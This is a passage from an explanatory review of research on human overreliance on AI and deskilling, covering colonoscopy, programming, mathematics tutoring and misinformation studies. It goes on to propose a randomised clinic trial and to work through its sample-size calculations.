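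The review finds little consensus on terms. Suppose a doctor first diagnoses an infection, then switches to overuse after reading a draft that correctly gives that as the cause. Different schools of research call this "appropriate reliance", "correct AI reliance" or "beneficial over-reliance". If the doctor wrongly diagnoses overuse before reading a draft with the same error, some researchers count that as overreliance, while Schemmer and colleagues leave such cases out.

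These choices can change a result greatly. In Berger and colleagues' data, the AI was wrong in about 23 of every 100 cases on average. People had already reached the same wrong answer in about 10 of those cases, and they switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in about 2.6 of the other 13. If people kept the answers on which they and the AI agreed, they accepted about 55% of all its wrong answers, which is overreliance in the usual sense. The rate is 20% if we count only the 13 cases where the AI's wrong answer contradicted a person's right one. A formula in the review's appendix divides the 2.6 switches by all 34 disagreements, which gives about 8%. Comparing two published overreliance rates therefore requires first checking what the researchers divided by.

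### When no single answer is right

All of these measures need someone to establish which outputs were right. For a long draft, researchers can do this claim by claim. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* counts how many unsupported statements a person corrects and how many true ones they change unnecessarily.

With claim-by-claim scoring, researchers can check whether the injured violinist accepted a false statement about the odds of recovery, but they can't score the choice between an operation and physiotherapy.

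Researchers could instead ask whether the advice matches the patient's values. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) examines how people choose between AI advisers on personal and moral questions when the advisers' decisions and reasons match their own in different ways. But a match is weak evidence of good judgment. The paper cites earlier research in which people examined an AI's reasoning less closely when they agreed with its conclusion, and in which AI advice influenced moral judgments even though it was inconsistent. A patient might also come to value whatever the AI emphasised. Researchers could recommend the operation to some patients and physiotherapy to others at random, and measure how much the advice changed their choices, but they still couldn't count how many patients had chosen correctly.

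## Testing whether use builds judgment or dependency

A doctor who accepts the right AI drafts and rejects the wrong ones may still be losing the ability to work without the software. Measures such as *d*′ describe how well someone judges outputs in one session with one interface. To find out what months of use do, researchers have to remove or change the AI and compare its users with people who never had it. Several teams did parts of this in 2025 and 2026.

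### Doing the task and judging the output

Dependency can weaken a doctor's ability to diagnose an elbow problem without an AI draft, or to notice when the draft's diagnosis is wrong. The two abilities overlap, because both draw on knowledge such as the signs of an infected joint, but a person can have one without the other. A good diagnostician may be too trusting or too rushed to question a draft. A receptionist who has learned that the software never reads the medication list may catch a mistake about ibuprofen without being able to treat anyone.

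A clinic has to test both how well people diagnose without the software and how well they spot errors in its drafts. A good diagnostician who trusts the software too readily would still get full marks on the first test. On the second, a receptionist might do better than some of the doctors, and the clinic wouldn't learn who could cope if the software went down.

### Colonoscopy on days without AI

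The best-known evidence that professionals lose skill after using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marked suspicious spots on the screen, but the doctors had it only on some days. In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

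The study had no group of doctors who never got the AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed to the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Adjusting for patients' age and sex barely changed the result, but no adjustment could remove the effect of a busier schedule. The centre that started with the highest detection rate, 39.7%, also had the largest fall. This could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

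Deskilling is also a less complete explanation because, in the months after the AI arrived, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations they did with it, compared with 28.4% of examinations before it arrived. If the AI helped and nothing else had changed, the rate with AI should have been at least as high as before. The difference could be due to chance, or the doctors may have become less watchful whether or not they were using the AI. But the patients or the workload could also have changed in ways that lowered the rates both with and without AI.

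*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. The researchers recorded how often thirteen doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm during 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
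| Inexperienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but neither group's results after the AI was gone differed significantly from its results before.

Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI, which could happen if they had become less attentive rather than less skilled. However, the Norwegian trial also had no group that never used AI. Its inexperienced doctors gained well over a year of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss. Three of the seven did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase.

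Trainees may even benefit from AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but their retrospective study covered only six doctors. The October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study.

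### When losing a skill is a fair trade

Even if the Polish doctors did lose some skill, the loss may have been worthwhile. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and pay more attention to the rest. A doctor who no longer has to search every frame for polyps can concentrate on exposing the whole bowel lining and deciding what to do about each growth. Van de Sande and colleagues compare this shift to using calculators and autopilots, and consider it unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the skills people need when the automation is absent, degraded or misleading.

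*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

A decline in users' ability to catch a tool's mistakes can cause more errors than a decline in their ability to work without it. Suppose a year of using AI drafts lowers a doctor's unaided accuracy by 10 percentage points, and the software is unavailable for 1% of messages. The clinic then sends about one more wrong answer per 1,000 messages. Now suppose the doctor's chance of catching a wrong draft falls from 60% to 40%, and 10% of drafts are wrong. The doctor then misses 20 more errors per 1,000 messages, even if the software is always available.

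Whether the trade is fair therefore depends largely on whether people can check the tool's work without the skill they have lost. Doctors can check the blood test without diagnostic skill, but checking the overuse inference takes much the same skill as making the diagnosis. The clinic could sensibly let doctors get slower at finding test results, but not let them forget how to recognise an infected joint.

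Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, point out that people who supervise AI-written code must be able to read it and find its errors, and they may not learn how if an AI does the work from the start. Wharton professor Hamsa Bastani has a similar worry about students, and warned in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton that people who use AI as a "crutch" may never build the basic skills they need to use it well. Bainbridge raised the same problem in 1983 about plant operators who had never run a plant by hand.

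### Learning to program with an assistant

Shen and Tamkin tested this with 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and could search the web. Half also had an AI assistant, based on the older model GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without using AI.

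People with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Lenharo. (Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 of 27 points, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17.) The difference was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill people most need when supervising AI-written code. People without the assistant made more errors while working, a median of three compared with one, and had to fix them without AI help. Those with the assistant were not significantly faster.

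Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted people by how they had used the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly find or check errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
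| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who asked for explanations or worked out the code themselves seem to have learned about as much as those without the assistant. But these groups were tiny, and people chose how to work, so those who asked about concepts may have been more interested in Trio to begin with.

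The experiment measured how well people learned something new, so it can't show whether experienced programmers lose skills they already have. Participants were also paid a flat fee and told to finish as fast as possible, which gave them little reason to learn.

### What happens when the assistant disappears

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, people worked on 15 fraction problems. One group had a GPT-5-based assistant for the first 12 and could get a solution by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning. This group solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% for people who had worked alone throughout.

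Much of that gap may come from how the researchers excluded participants. They removed anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could pass this test by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone and six of the 191 with the assistant. If the excluded people had solved, on average, a tenth of the last three problems, adding them back would shrink the gap from 17 percentage points to about two.

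To address this problem, Liu and colleagues ran a second experiment with 667 people. This time everyone first solved three easy problems alone, and the researchers used those results to decide whom to exclude, removing about 12% of one group and 13% of the other. People who had used the assistant then solved 71% of the problems, compared with 77% for the others. This gap was much smaller than in the first experiment but still significant (*p* = 0.019), while the difference in skipped problems was no longer significant. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, people who had used the assistant solved 76% of the final questions, compared with 89% for the others.

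In the second experiment, the researchers also asked people how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | Share of the group | Final problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 61% | 65% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% |
| No assistant available | – | 77% |

People who took answers may have been less able or less motivated from the start, so their results don't establish that taking answers does harm and taking hints doesn't. People who ignored the assistant had practised in much the same way as those who never had one, yet their solve rate was 12 percentage points higher. They must already have been more able or more motivated, even though the three easy problems had shown no significant difference.

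Each session lasted about 15 minutes, and the final test came immediately afterwards. People did worse just after losing the assistant, perhaps because they had practised less or resented having to work again. The results don't show whether the effect lasts until the next day or builds up over months.

### Tutors that give hints

To find out whether hints are better than answers, researchers have to decide who gets which. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues did this with nearly a thousand high school mathematics students in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024). Some students practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints without revealing the answer, and some without AI. All then took a test without AI. The table combines figures from an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, and KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT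 as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*.

| Students practised with | Practice problems solved, compared with no AI | Test score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Hint-giving tutor | 127% more | About the same |

The hints prevented most of the harm, but they didn't help students learn more than they would have by practising alone. A school that looked only at practice scores would have concluded that the tutor more than doubled students' ability.

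AI companies now offer similar features, such as ChatGPT's Study Mode and the Learning and Explanatory modes in Claude Code. Shen and Tamkin mention these modes but didn't test them. Users in a hurry can switch such a mode off or open another chatbot that just gives them the answer. Liu and colleagues expect features like these to help only "at the margins" because the temptation to hand over the work remains.

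### Students who learned more with AI

Ordinary chatbots don't always harm learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to read about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen group could use any generative AI, and the rest could use none. Students with access to AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on a test taken without AI immediately afterward, and 5.1 points higher on another test a week later. Both differences are about 0.27 standard deviations.

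About half of the students who used AI worked with it, mainly by asking it to explain things, and about a third had it do the work. In the first session, the students who had AI do the work wrote clearly better essays than students without AI, but this advantage had disappeared a week later, when everyone wrote alone. Students who asked for explanations kept most of their gain in test scores, but the two groups' results a week later (0.29 and 0.19 standard deviations) are too imprecise to show a real difference.

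Students with AI also broke the rules more often on the first test. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating could explain up to about a third of the immediate gain.

The setting may explain why these students learned more with AI while Shen and Tamkin's programmers learned less. The students knew they would be tested, and right answers earned them tickets in a lottery with $100 prizes. They also spent as long on the task as students without AI, using the time they saved on writing to read and search. Outside a laboratory, many people would use that time for something else. A doctor with forty messages, for example, would probably move on to the next one instead of asking the software to explain the elbow.

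People's own estimates of AI's effect were unreliable. Students without AI thought it would have raised their scores on the second test by 25 percentage points, about five times the actual effect. Students who had used it estimated 3.8 points, which was much closer.

### Four weeks of checking news with a chatbot

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed people for longer, in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged alone whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot and judged them again, then judged new ones alone. Of the 105 people who started, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded another 10 for failing attention checks, which left 67.

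Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. But when people judged new items alone after the conversation, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0.

The judgments people made at the start of each session suggest a less alarming explanation for this than the loss of a skill. The accuracy of those judgments fell by 6.8 points over the four weeks, which was not significant. If people had lost the ability to spot fakes, they should have been worse before the conversation as well as after it. They may instead have been tired by then, or slow to start thinking for themselves again. However, the confidence interval for that change runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so the study can't rule out a lasting loss.

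The drop in accuracy after the conversations came almost entirely from fake items. People seem to have become worse at telling real items from fake ones, at least for the rest of that session. If they had only become more inclined to call everything real, their accuracy on real items would have risen, but it didn't.

The study had no group that judged the same news without using the chatbot, so people might have done worse by week 4 anyway, out of boredom or because the later items were harder. Rani and colleagues had also removed the six items that their system got wrong in testing. Participants were therefore right to be persuaded nearly every time, and the experiment can't show whether they could have recognised the chatbot's mistakes.

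### A test of both abilities

These studies suggest how to test the effect of a new interface. For the clinic's software, the steps would be:

1. Before anyone uses the software, all doctors answer old patient messages alone. They also judge drafts, some of which contain planted errors.
2. The researchers randomly assign each doctor to work without AI, with the ordinary drafting software or with the new interface.
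3. The doctors work this way for several months.
4. All doctors answer new messages without AI.
5. All doctors judge new drafts from the familiar model, some with planted errors.
6. All doctors judge drafts from a changed model, which makes different kinds of mistakes.

The pretest lets researchers check whether the groups were similar at the start and decide whom to exclude before the AI has affected anyone's results. It has to measure both abilities, because a doctor may start out good at diagnosis but poor at judging drafts.

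The group without AI shows what would have happened anyway, which neither colonoscopy study could establish. It also keeps researchers from comparing a new design only with a worse one. In the mathematics classes, the hint-giving tutor looks much better than the ordinary chatbot but no better than practising alone.

Keeping this group from using AI is difficult. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin had to change recruitment platforms and record people's screens. Over several months, some doctors in the trial would probably paste a message into a chatbot on their phone. The trial's researchers should record this but keep those doctors in their original groups, because removing them would undo the random assignment.

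The final tests should come at the start of a working day, before anyone has used the software, because Rani and colleagues found a much clearer drop in accuracy just after people had used the chatbot than before. Repeating the tests a month after everyone has stopped using the AI would show whether any loss lasts, which might explain why the Polish and Norwegian results differ.

Low motivation can also look like low skill. People who skip a fraction problem may be able to solve it but see no reason to, especially when wrong answers have no consequences. To test for this, the researchers could pay doctors for right answers on some of the test messages. If the gap between groups disappears on those messages, the doctors can still do the task but have become less willing to think.

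Doctors should judge the drafts on a plain screen, whichever interface they have been using. A doctor who has worked for months with a note saying "medication list not checked" may have learned to check the list, or only to respond to the note. If the doctor catches the ibuprofen mistake only when the note is there, the interface is useful, but the doctor hasn't learned to check the list without it. A second set of drafts, judged on each doctor's usual screen, would show how much the interface helps while it is present.

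As in training, many of the drafts should be correct. The patients must be fictitious so that no planted error can affect a real patient. The group without AI also needs a short introduction to the software before judging its drafts. Otherwise, that group might do badly only because the screen is unfamiliar.

The drafts from a changed model test whether doctors have learned to judge outputs in general or only to spot one model's usual errors. Suppose the familiar software attributes pain to overuse whenever a patient mentions sport, while the changed version gets those cases right but misses infections in patients with diabetes. Doctors who ask what else could explain the pain are more likely to catch both kinds of error than those who have only learned to distrust the software about sport.

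### What each pattern of results would mean

The table shows how to interpret the results for doctors who used the new interface, compared with the group that worked without AI. "Better" at judging drafts means telling good drafts from bad ones more accurately, not just being more cautious.

| New messages, without AI | Drafts from the familiar model | Drafts from a changed model | Likely meaning |
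|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Better | Better | Use has built both skill and judgment |
| Same | Better | Better | Doctors have learned to check drafts at no cost to their own skill |
| Same | Better | Same or worse | Doctors have learned one model's weaknesses, and an update will make those lessons useless or harmful |
| Better | Worse | Worse | Doctors have learned medicine from the software but now trust it too readily |
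| Worse | Better | Better | The trade may be fair if the clinic has a plan for outages |
| Worse | Same | Worse | Doctors can manage only while the software stays as it is |
| Worse | Worse | Worse | Doctors have become dependent on the software |

In the fifth pattern, doctors get worse at diagnosis but better at judging drafts, as supporters of skill reallocation hope. This is plausible for checks such as comparing a test result with the record. It would be surprising for the elbow pain, because the doctor uses much the same knowledge to diagnose it and to question the draft. If it did happen, it would be good evidence that doctors can check drafts without the diagnostic skill they have lost.

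Comparing the new interface with the ordinary software shows whether the design helps, which is a different question from whether use builds judgment or dependency. Suppose doctors who used the ordinary software diagnose 6 percentage points fewer cases correctly than those without AI, and doctors who used the new interface diagnose 2 points fewer. The new design has prevented two thirds of the loss. A hospital that has already decided to use AI should adopt the new interface, while one that is still deciding has to weigh the remaining loss against the time the software saves.

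### How many people the test needs

A small study can easily miss an important loss. The number of people each group needs depends on the size of the effect, *d*, measured in standard deviations. For the usual significance level of 5% and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, it is approximately

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² = 15.7 / *d*².

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the effect. Because *d* is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

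| Effect to detect | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.8 standard deviations | About 26 |
| 0.5 | About 64 |
| 0.2 | About 390 |
| 0.1 | About 1,570 |

A sensible effect size to plan for is 0.2 standard deviations. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, the share of problems solved was 71% instead of 77%, a loss of 0.20 standard deviations. Contractor and Reyes pooled 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments on AI and learning and found an average gain of 0.18, although individual results ranged from clear losses to large gains.

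Shen and Tamkin had 26 people per group, enough to reliably detect only effects of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. They had planned for an effect of 0.85, half the effect in a pilot study with 20 people. The difference they found, 0.74, was significant, but significant results from a study this small tend to be exaggerated. If the true effect were 0.2, the study would have had only about an 11% chance of reaching significance, and any significant result would have had to be at least 0.56, nearly three times the true effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.3, so the actual loss could be modest or very large.

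With three groups, the clinic's test needs about 1,180 doctors to complete it. If doctors dropped out at the same rate as in Rani and colleagues' study (28 of 105), the researchers would have to recruit about 1,600. A good pretest can greatly reduce the number needed because it accounts for initial differences between doctors. If pretest and final scores have a correlation of *r*, the number needed is multiplied by 1 − *r*². With a correlation of 0.7, about 200 doctors per group would be enough.

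Assigning whole clinics instead of individual doctors raises the number of doctors a study needs, because colleagues tend to resemble each other and each additional doctor from the same clinic adds less information. With 10 doctors per clinic and a correlation of 0.05 between colleagues' scores, the number needed rises by 45%. Assigning whole clinics may still be the only practical choice, since doctors who share an office also share tips and software.

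The researchers also need enough people to conclude that an interface does no harm. A difference that isn't significant may only mean that the study was too small, as with the news judgments people made at the start of each session. With 390 people per group, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.14 standard deviations either side of the measured difference. If the groups came out equal, the researchers could rule out a loss greater than that, and a hospital could decide whether a smaller loss was acceptable.

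A clinic with 12 doctors can't run this test alone, though it could join a trial across many hospitals. In the meantime, it could follow van de Sande and colleagues' advice to audit performance with and without AI separately and to schedule regular practice with the software off. Doctors could spend one afternoon a month on old messages with known outcomes, which would provide both the practice and the data. If their scores fell month after month, the clinic would have good reason to schedule more practice, even though scores from so few doctors couldn't prove that the software had caused the decline.
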